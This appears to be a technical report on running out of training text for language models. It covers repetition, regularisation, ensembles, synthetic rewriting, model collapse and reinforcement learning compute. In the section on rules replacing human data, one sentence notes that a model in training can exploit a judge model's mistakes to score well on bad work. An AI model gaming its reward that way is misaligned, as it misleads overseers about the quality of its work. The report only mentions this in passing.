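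Small models have been trained at ratios much higher than 240. Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, had a ratio of about 1,300. At that ratio, a run slightly smaller than Grok 4's would use all 300 trillion tokens, so developers can't scale such a model up to the frontier without lowering its ratio.

Diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing it from left to right, also need more text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that these models follow the same square-root rule, but need 2 to 5 times as much text at a given compute budget if no text is repeated. Because compute grows with the square of the text, the dense limit of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would fall by a factor of 4 to 25. Diffusion models tolerate far more repetition, though, which offsets at least some of this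 reduction.

If budgets had stopped growing in mid-2026, with the largest run at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, better chips alone would not have brought a dense model to the limit of available text until 2033. A forecast that text will run out in 2027 or 2028 therefore depends on budgets continuing to grow until then.

### A web that grows slowly

New text can postpone the limit only if it arrives fast enough. To keep up with compute, the stock of text must grow by the square root of compute's growth factor. If compute grows 5x a year, text must grow 2.24x, an increase of 124%. If compute grows 1.4x a year, text needs to grow only 18%.

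The real growth rate is probably well below both. Villalobos and colleagues assumed between 0 and 10% a year. The number of internet users grows by 2–4% a year, and so does the amount of text on an average page. Google's index has shown no clear growth over a decade, perhaps because 2–16% of links stop working each year or because Google leaves out the least useful pages.

While compute grows quickly, 10% annual growth in web text would delay the dense limit only slightly, from 2.5 years to 2.8. But if compute grew only 1.4x a year, the same growth in text would delay the limit from 12 years to 27. Slow growth of the web is therefore a serious problem only if spending on compute keeps rising.

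AI could make the web grow faster. OpenAI's models alone generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the production of text, images and video is speeding up, but says it is unclear how useful this material is for pretraining.

### Worse text at the margin

Developers presumably use their best text first, so each addition to a corpus is likely to be worse than what came before. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that every new token comes from the same kind of source, so their formula doesn't account for this decline. Nesov suggests that falling quality is one reason the best ratio has risen from 20 tokens per parameter to 40.

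One of Nesov's readers argued that very large corpora already repeat many of the same ideas, so twenty explanations of an equation may teach a model little more than ten do. Another replied that text with no new ideas still helps, because the world contains a huge number of rare facts. A model may have a poor grasp of a fact that comes up once in a hundred billion tokens, and more text gives it more examples. This explains why models keep improving with more data, although by less and less.

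The value of low-quality text also depends on compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough compute, a model trained on raw Common Crawl would beat models trained on filtered versions. For some filters this would take around 10³⁰ FLOP, which the largest runs would reach in early 2030 if compute grows 5x a year and about 2048 if it grows 1.4x a year. If the projection is right, the rule that only 10–40% of web text is usable will become too strict for very large runs. However, the projection is based on dense models trained on a small sample of the archive, and the full archive probably contains many more duplicates. Filtering will still matter for runs in the next few years.

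### Private messages and social media

Search engines can't reach most of what people write online. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 100 trillion tokens on Facebook, 17 trillion on Twitter and 8 trillion in Instagram posts. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, they scaled up each platform's text by its share of web traffic and averaged the four results. The average was about 760 trillion tokens, but it is only a rough guide because the results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion.

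Messaging apps hold over 1,000 trillion more tokens. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and an average message had 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert that to 4.5 tokens, but their own rate of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. This correction raises the yearly total for Meta's apps from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion.

Adding these other sources to a high estimate for the indexed web could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, about three times the indexed web alone. Three times the text supports nine times the compute, so if compute grows 5x a year, training runs would reach the limit 1.4 years later.

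Developers are unlikely to get that much. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages, and rival companies control the platforms. A company that used only its own users' posts would gain much less, since even Facebook's total of 100 trillion tokens is before filtering.

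### Images, video and hired writers

Estimates for images and video depend on how many text tokens each image counts as. Villalobos and colleagues used 30, which lies between a low estimate of 3 and the hundreds that image models often use. They counted each second of video as one image and estimated 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. But their stated assumptions for video give about 4,300 trillion, which is a trillion seconds uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion.

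If video tokens were as useful as text tokens, adding 1,350 trillion of them to the 300 trillion of text would delay the dense limit by about two years at 5x growth, and adding 10,000 trillion would delay it by more than four. But a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, and it is much harder to predict than the next token of a text because it can take vastly more forms. Most of what a language model could learn from a video may be in the words. People speak 100–160 words a minute, or 2 to 3 tokens a second, so ten years of YouTube contain at most about 30 trillion tokens of speech, less than the largest text corpora disclosed in 2025.

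Other recordings are even more plentiful. Sensors in connected devices could supply 100,000 trillion tokens a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and astronomy and genetics also produce enormous files. Most of this data is noisy or repetitive, and there is little evidence that training on it makes language models better at the tasks people use them for.

Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 100 trillion different tokens developers can use from the web. If compute grows 5x a year, a year of this work would postpone the limit by about nine months.

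## What does extra compute buy when the corpus is fixed?

A developer with no new text can train on the old text again. The first few repeats improve a model almost as much as new text would, but after that the benefit fades. Other methods, such as training several models on the same corpus and averaging their predictions, can produce further gains, but each gain takes far more compute.

### What a repeated token is worth

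Most large language models before 2023 trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the whole corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of training for more. The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

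They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes minus one, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. The second pass is then worth 97% of a pass over new text, and each later pass about 6.5% less than the one before. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

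- 4 passes: 10 + 150 × (1 − e^(−3 ÷ 15)) ≈ 37 trillion effective tokens
- 15 passes: 10 + 150 × (1 − e^(−14 ÷ 15)) ≈ 101 trillion
- Unlimited passes: 160 trillion

With four passes, the model processes 40 trillion tokens and needs 8% more compute than it would to learn as much from new text. With 15 passes, it needs 49% more. The model learns 41% as much from the fifteenth pass alone as from a pass over new text, and only 8% as much from the fortieth.

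The ceiling of 16 times the corpus is far above the 3 to 5 times that Villalobos and colleagues assumed when they estimated the stock of text. But the formula can't represent extra passes making a model worse, as they eventually did in the experiments. For a model trained for 44 passes, it predicted a much lower error than the model actually had. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better training settings could prevent the damage from extra passes.

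They also tested how much a model can learn from a tiny corpus. With 100 million tokens, about as much filtered web text as exists in Basque or Slovenian, the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes cut the error by more than half. They put the extra compute at about 7,000x, though 60 times the parameters and 60 passes would require only 3,600x.

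### Why repetition leads to memorising

A document contains patterns that recur elsewhere, such as grammar and common facts, and details that occur nowhere else, such as a rare name or a typing error. On the first pass, only the general patterns help a model predict the next token. On later passes, the model can also use the unique details as cues to reproduce text it has memorised from that document. This lowers the error on the training text but does not improve predictions on new text, and can make them worse.

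A larger model has more room to memorise. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the harm depends mainly on one ratio:

z = (passes − 1) × parameters ÷ different tokens

Repeating text raised the error by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte compared with training on new text for the same compute. For a model that processes 20 tokens per parameter in total, four passes over the text give a z of 0.6 and an extra error of about 0.012, while 16 passes give a z of 12 and an extra error of about 0.29.

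This ratio explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the corpus in proportion to model size, the best number for web text stayed close to 4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

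They also give a much lower value for repeated text than the 2023 formula does. For models that process up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token is worth half a new one after four to five passes, compared with about 25 passes under the formula. Four passes over the 1 billion tokens were worth 3.4 passes of new text for a model with 59 million parameters and 2.8 for one with 1 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.7.

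Both studies can be right that four passes barely raise the error. Error falls slowly as data increases, so a small rise can correspond to a lot of missing text. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the methods. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common protection against memorising, and compared repeated runs directly with measured single-pass runs, whereas the 2023 fit left out most of the runs in which memorising made the model worse.

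Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row, rather than going through the whole corpus before starting again, raised the error by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code tolerated fewer passes than prose, presumably because it is more predictable, so a model runs out of new things to learn from it sooner. Splitting words into different tokens on each pass reduced the harm from 16 passes but made results slightly worse with four or fewer. This fits the explanation above, since a model can't recognise a passage as easily when its tokens change.

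### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. The most common kind, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it the same way, so the model retains general patterns better than one-off details.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get on fixed text with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, however many passes it made over the text. With weight decay about 30 times stronger for the largest models, the error kept falling as the models grew. The best number of passes was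 still only 8 to 16, so the stronger weight decay helped mainly by making larger models useful.

The best single model did as well as ordinary training would with 2.09 times the text. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of five such models raised that to 3.75 times. Extrapolating to a single infinitely large model gives 2.29 times, and extrapolating to an ensemble of infinitely many such models gives 5.17 times.

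Ensembling helps because a text often contains several clues to the next token, and a single model tends to learn only some of them. Each member of an ensemble starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order, so it learns different clues and memorises different accidental details. Averaging keeps the useful clues and reduces the effect of those details. Kim and colleagues found that members of a large ensemble should memorise somewhat more than a model used alone. For the ensemble members, they doubled the number of passes over the text and halved the weight decay.

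The compute used can be calculated from the sizes of the models and the number of passes. If the best ordinary model, with about 600 million parameters, made eight passes, the best single model with strong weight decay used 2.3 times as much compute, and the ensemble used about 23 times as much. Compared with one pass over the same text by a model with 20 tokens per parameter, the single model used about 1,100 times as much compute and the ensemble about 11,000 times as much.

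An ensemble of five models also takes five times as much compute to run as a single model. In a test with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, training one small model on text the ensemble had written kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement without the extra compute to run it.

Kim and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the ensemble scored 10 points higher than ordinary training on 4 billion tokens, and smaller batches alone accounted for 3.9 of those points. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches, so the saving from repetition and ensembling alone must be smaller.

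### Do diffusion models use scarce text better?

Diffusion language models can keep improving for hundreds of passes over the same text because each pass hides a different random set of tokens for them to fill in, so they rarely repeat the same task. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai's team and Jinjie Ni's team separately reported that diffusion models beat ordinary next-token models when text is scarce.

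*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests whether this advantage survives better regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens of web text, first with the usual weight decay and then with much more. The table gives the models' prediction error on new text in nats per token (lower is better).

| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
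|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, usual | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

Diffusion models outperformed next-token models at all three sizes with the usual weight decay, but with strong weight decay, next-token models did at least as well and used far less compute. At 257 million parameters, the next-token model made 16 passes over the corpus and the diffusion model made up to 500, about 31 times as many.

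The comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because the figures for diffusion are upper limits on its error and the true values may be lower. Xu and colleagues also retuned the learning rate, the size of each update, for next-token models but not for diffusion models. Some of the next-token models' improvement may therefore come from the learning rate, and a retuned diffusion model might catch up. Still, these results don't justify using 31 times the compute. In a separate 2025 study of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Zitian Gao and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation makes next-token models competitive.

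Random masking can help an ordinary model too. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on each text twice, once intact and once with up to half its tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder to recognise a document by its details, so the model has to rely more on general patterns. At 200–400 million unique tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, and it took roughly twice the compute.

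Its effect on practical tests was less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45%, which is worse than guessing, to 55%. Most of the other scores barely changed.

### Scaling laws for a fixed corpus

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has separate terms for parameters and data, so it implies that extra text lowers the error by the same amount for small and large models. But Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and found that larger models benefited more from extra text. A small model can't learn everything in even the smallest corpus, so more text hardly helps it.

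Their replacement, called SoftQ, combines the two limits before converting them into error:

error = E + (A ÷ N^ρ + B ÷ U^(ρ ÷ (1 + α)))^(α ÷ ρ)

When one of the two terms inside the brackets is much larger than the other, it almost entirely determines the result. The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor shifts from model size to the amount of text. When fitted to the three smaller corpora, SoftQ predicted the error at 400 million tokens to within about 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the older formula.

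Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, take a different approach and separate the causes of error into three terms:

h = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ T^β + c × N^γ ÷ D^δ

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of distinct examples, and T the total number of examples processed, counting repeats. The terms represent the error from using too small a model, training too little, and memorising. The predicted error rises with h, from the lowest achievable level to that of a model that has learned nothing.

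More passes increase T and shrink only the middle term. With unlimited compute that term disappears, and each corpus has a best model size. At that size, the gain from adding parameters equals the harm from more memorising, so α × a ÷ N^α equals γ × c × N^γ ÷ D^δ. A larger model isn't worthwhile, however much compute is available.

Kim and colleagues' models kept improving as they grew, which seems to contradict this, but they increased the weight decay for larger models, while Bryant and Liu fit their constants to one training method at a time. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the results of larger runs or larger corpora better than the competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests on four new sets of experiments and five published ones. It also accounts for the price of data. When data is free, its recommendation matches that of Hoffmann and colleagues, and as data gets more expensive, it favours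 smaller corpora and more passes.

### The exchange rate between compute and data

The results are easier to compare as an exchange rate, the number of times a developer must double compute to get the benefit of doubling the text. The table shows this rate, calculated from the gains above. The diffusion figure is very rough. It uses the results with ordinary weight decay and assumes that the 0.28 drop in error at 257 million parameters is equivalent to having about twice as much text, because Kim and colleagues found that a drop of 0.32 was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much.

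| Use of extra compute | Compared with | Text multiple | Compute multiple | Compute doublings per doubling of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1 pass | 3.7 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 15 passes (same formula) | 4 passes | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 40 passes (same formula) | 15 passes | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 5.3 passes, no weight decay (Chai and Xiong) | 1 pass | 3.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Larger model, strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | best ordinary model | 2.1 | about 2.3 | 1.1 |
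| Five models instead of one (Kim and colleagues) | best single model | 1.8 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Random masking (Xu and colleagues) | strong weight decay | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Diffusion (Xu and colleagues) | next-token model, usual weight decay | about 2 | about 60 | about 6 |

A few passes and better regularisation require little more than one doubling of compute for each doubling of text. After that, each doubling of text requires two to four times as many doublings of compute. A developer would therefore use the methods roughly in that order and turn to ensembles only when more passes and larger models no longer help.

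These multiples cannot simply be combined, because the experiments used different corpora and starting points. For example, Kim and colleagues' ordinary models already made many passes over the data, so their multiple of 3.75 is in addition to the gain from repetition.

### From a billion tokens to a hundred trillion

All these corpora are far smaller than the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text. The largest, in the 2023 study, had 178 billion. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion, and Xu and colleagues up to 400 million.

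Formulas that give similar predictions for small corpora can give very different ones for large corpora. For very large models with strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues' fit implies an error of about 0.84 at 100 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues' fits never fall below about 1.9, however much text there is. The groups' set-ups differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Kim and colleagues also infer that their data savings would stay constant at any scale, but they measured those savings over only an eightfold range.

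Very large corpora may also contain more repetition than their developers realise. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 192 million educational web documents from which exact and near copies had already been removed. They converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found its closest match. In samples of up to about a million documents, the closest matches became more similar at a steady, predictable rate as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million, the similarity rose much faster.

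They also found that capable models respond to such matches as if they were repeats. In a weak model, an English text and its German translation pushed the parameters in unrelated directions. In stronger models, the two pushed them in increasingly similar directions. Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent documents a corpus of n documents is worth:

n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1) ÷ K)

Here K is the number of distinct meanings in the corpus, and ρ (unrelated to the constant in SoftQ) measures how similarly the model learns from two documents with the same meaning. If every meaning appears in ten documents, the corpus's effective size is about half its actual size when ρ is 0.1 and about a sixth when ρ is 0.5. Because ρ is higher for better models, the same corpus has a smaller effective size for them.

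If so, the first official repeat of a frontier corpus may expose a model to many of its ideas for the fifth or tenth time, and repeated tokens would start to lose value earlier than in the experiments. But the evidence is indirect. Two documents with similar meanings can contain different facts, and educational pages probably overlap more than the web as a whole. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise paraphrases, so their training tests used exact copies, which they call a worst case, and models of up to 344 million parameters. Redundancy also lowers the value of new text, so the gap between new and repeated text may be smaller.

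The useful number of passes hardly changed when the corpus grew with the model, which is the best reason to extrapolate to larger corpora. In Chai and Xiong's fits for 0.5 billion and 1 billion tokens, the error stopped falling after 5.3 to 5.6 passes, at about 40 times the compute of a well-balanced single pass. For 100 trillion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so at the same ratio repetition would stay useful up to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest runs grow 5x a year from Grok 4's level, they will reach that size in late 2028. They will reach it in 2030 at 2.9x a year, and in about 2041 at 1.4x, the rate of hardware progress alone.

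Moderate weight decay would probably raise this limit. Xu and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model did best with 64 passes over 400 million tokens, using only twice the usual weight decay. A model with the same amount of text per parameter but no weight decay should do best after about eight passes, according to Chai and Xiong's trend.

The more elaborate methods would take too much compute at this scale. Kim and colleagues' best single model had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have 700 trillion parameters, and eight passes would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 30 times the central guess for the largest run of 2030. Training five such models for 16 passes each would take ten times as much. For now, those results apply mainly to small languages and specialised subjects, where a developer may have only a few billion tokens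 and can afford thousands of times the compute of a single pass.

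## When does training on self-generated data become affordable?

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write more. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a generated token takes 8 in total, only a third more than a human-written one. The compute needed rises quickly if most of the output is useless. If a developer generates 16 tokens for every one worth keeping, each kept token takes 16 × 2 + 6 = 38 operations per parameter, about six times as many as a human-written token.

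If a share p of the output is good enough to keep, each kept token takes 2 ÷ p + 6 operations. That comes to 26 if the model succeeds one time in ten and 2,006 if it succeeds one time in a thousand. A better model can therefore make an unaffordable method affordable, even if chips don't improve.

Training on generated text also has to improve the model. A model that trains on everything it writes mostly relearns what it had already learned, so new information has to come from another source.

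| Method | Operations per parameter | For each | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 6 | token of human text | the text |
| Rewriting, with a rewriter of the same size | 10 | rewritten token | the rewriter, if it learned from other data |
| Keeping one solution in 16 | 38 | kept token | a checker |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 8–10 | generated token | a checker |
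| Reinforcement learning on ordinary text (8 attempts of 1,000 tokens) | 64,000 | token of human text | the text |

### Why generation uses chips poorly

These counts understate the cost in money, because chips usually have lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train on it. Memory speed limits generation, so a 2025 chip has to generate about 300 texts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each text also needs memory for its intermediate results, and longer texts need more, so fewer of them fit at once.

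Rewriting short documents suits the hardware well because a developer can process thousands of them in any order. Reinforcement learning is harder because the attempts are long and vary in length, and the model should learn from recent ones. If the system waits for the slowest attempt before each update, many chips sit idle. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reduced the waiting by letting some chips generate continuously while others trained and sent them new parameters. The model reached about the same final performance with less compute.

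*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes a lower utilisation for generation than for pretraining and treats checking a mathematical answer as taking almost no compute. Developers can also reduce training compute. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (2026) reports that updating a model on as few as half of its generated tokens worked as well as using all of them. By the simple count, this lowers the compute per generated token from 8 operations to 5.

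### Filtering and pseudo-labels

A model uses the least compute when it judges existing text, which takes 2 operations per parameter for each token. A 1-billion-parameter model could score all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase.

Pseudo-labelling costs about the same. A model trained on a small labelled dataset predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and the developer trains on the predictions the model is most confident about. The examples may be new, but their labels are only the first model's predictions, including its confident mistakes.

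Selecting data more carefully takes more compute. In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) survey methods that measure how each example would change the model's parameters. This is generally a better guide to an example's usefulness than the model's internal representation of it, but it also requires a backward pass, which triples the compute needed for scoring. Most developers who use such methods therefore select their data once, before training, although an example's usefulness changes as the model learns. Choosing examples close to the target task works best when that task differs from the rest of the training data, while choosing difficult examples works best when the budget is large.

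### Rewriting a corpus

In corpus rewriting, a model turns existing documents into other forms, such as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reading the original documents takes the same amount if they are equally long. The total is then 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.4% of a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At Olmo 3's rate of compute per dollar, the rewriting would cost about $7 million, or $22 million if utilisation were only a third as high.

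GPT-4's training took about five times as much compute, so leading developers could have afforded such a project by 2023. A much smaller rewriter may also be good enough. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Maini and colleagues that there was little benefit from rewriters with more than about 3 billion parameters. At that size, the whole job takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

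Roberts and colleagues calculated how much of a corpus to rewrite when the compute used for rewriting counts against the training budget. They trained models on educational web pages mixed with rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. Larger models can use more rewrites because rewriting takes less compute relative to training. For the largest model, with 22 billion parameters, rewriting added about 5% to the compute needed to train on a token.

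That model had an average error of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on natural text alone. The rewriter's error was lower, at 0.972, but the new model beat it on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The rewriter's quality therefore does not strictly limit a model trained on its output.

Some of the improvement came from knowledge the rewriter, SmolLM2, had gained elsewhere. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%, and training on rewrites alone cut the error on code from 1.04 to 0.53. SmolLM2 had trained on specialised mathematics and code collections that the educational pages did not include. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to provide such knowledge.

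A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is closer to that developer's situation. They used only 5 billion tokens of natural text and trained each rewriter on them, at the same size as the model it would help train. They then trained it to rewrite using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. Models trained only on repeated natural text got worse after about three passes. Adding rewrites lowered the error at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24.

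The rewriter could add few facts in this case. New wording probably makes a document harder to memorise, as random masking does. If so, rewriting works partly as regularisation, and stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap with repeated text. On general knowledge questions, natural text was slightly better up to a budget of six passes. Rewrites also helped less with a different web corpus.

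Roberts and colleagues also describe three earlier studies, none of which counted the compute used to generate text. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models and found that a mix with about 30% rephrased text worked best, while rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. Qin and colleagues (2026) projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models larger than 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter result is evidence against that projection, though it comes from one rewriter and one corpus.

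### Model collapse

In model collapse, models deteriorate as each generation trains on the output of the one before. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases, so the next model doesn't learn them and can't pass them on. Random errors also build up.

Estimating an average shows how this works. Suppose the first estimate comes from real measurements and has an error variance of 1. Someone then generates the same number of artificial measurements around that estimate, discards the real ones and estimates again. The new sample adds its own random error, so the variance doubles, and after ten generations it is 10. If the person keeps all the earlier data instead, the sample added at generation i makes up only 1/i of the total. It adds only 1/i² to the variance, which never exceeds

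1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π² ÷ 6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies how widely this result applies. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also finds that adding synthetic data to the original real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. The share of real data still falls towards zero as synthetic data accumulates. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of "model collapse", therefore points out that a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent it.

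*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes the opposite, that collapse generally persists as long as synthetic data makes up a lasting share of the mixture. Much of the conflict comes from how the paper defines collapse. It compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of purely real data, and it counts a lasting loss of accuracy as collapse even if the error does not keep growing. A developer with no more real text would instead compare training on the existing real text alone with training on that text plus synthetic text.

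Keeping old data doesn't always prevent model collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can for well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse despite it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, cites research stressing the need for a high share of real data. The risk still looks manageable for developers who keep their human corpora and mix in filtered model output. Most of the theory also assumes that nobody corrects the generated data, whereas a checker can remove errors before the next model learns them.

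### Keeping the correct solutions

In rejection sampling, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the developer trains on the solutions that pass. The new information comes from the checker, which supplies at most one bit per attempt because it returns only pass or fail. It may also pass a correct answer that the model reached by bad reasoning.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 40,000 solutions that Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, had produced in this way. If each solution had 10,000 tokens and only one in 16 attempts passed, generating them would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost less than $1,000 at Olmo 3's rate. In an experiment described in *Slowdown After 2028*, only about 1,000 worked solutions brought ordinary models close to the level of models trained with reinforcement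 learning.

But imitating another model's solutions can damage other skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemma 3 got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. A Qwen model also lost some skills but improved at certain knowledge and planning tasks, probably because its teacher came from the same family and worked similarly. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts still caused some forgetting, but less.

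Rejection sampling also fails when no attempt at a problem succeeds. *CoScale-RL* (2026) first collects more worked solutions for such problems, then moves on to reinforcement learning once the model can solve them often enough.

### When rules replace human data

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far a model can get without human examples. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human games, whereas AlphaZero started with random moves, played against itself, and learned to favour the moves that led to wins. The rules of the game decided every result, so each additional game provided more data with a reliable result. Because the opponent was equally strong, the program kept getting a useful mix of wins and losses.

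Language models can't yet learn from self-generated data from the start. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they have too many possible actions, so an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. Random chess moves still end in a result, but random words will almost never solve an equation. Developers therefore pretrain the model on human text until it sometimes succeeds.

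Most text also has no equivalent of the chess rules that determine who won. A program can compare a number with a known answer or run tests on code, but it can't check whether a history essay is right or a business plan will work. Another model can judge such writing, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that this makes every attempt cost more. The model in training can also learn to get high scores for bad work by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

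### How reinforcement learning improves with compute

In the usual method, the model attempts each problem several times, often 16. The training program gives each attempt a score and subtracts the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

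If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is almost 100% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. A model therefore learns most efficiently from problems of medium difficulty, and teaching it to solve very hard ones takes a lot of compute.

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance grows with more of this training, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of new problems that a model solves:

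success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the highest rate the model can reach. M is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times M gives 91% of the gain, and a hundred times M gives 99%.

The study's largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $400,000 at an early 2026 Blackwell rent of $4.08 per chip-hour. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Most changes to the method only made the model approach its performance limit faster, but some raised the limit. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer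 needs to fit the whole curve to choose a method from small experiments.

The limit applies to one model and one set of problems, and a larger model can raise it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters matched the performance of the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Cheng and colleagues also fitted such curves but found that the curves' accuracy depended on the training problems and the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports predictable patterns outside language models too, where the best model size follows a power law in training compute.

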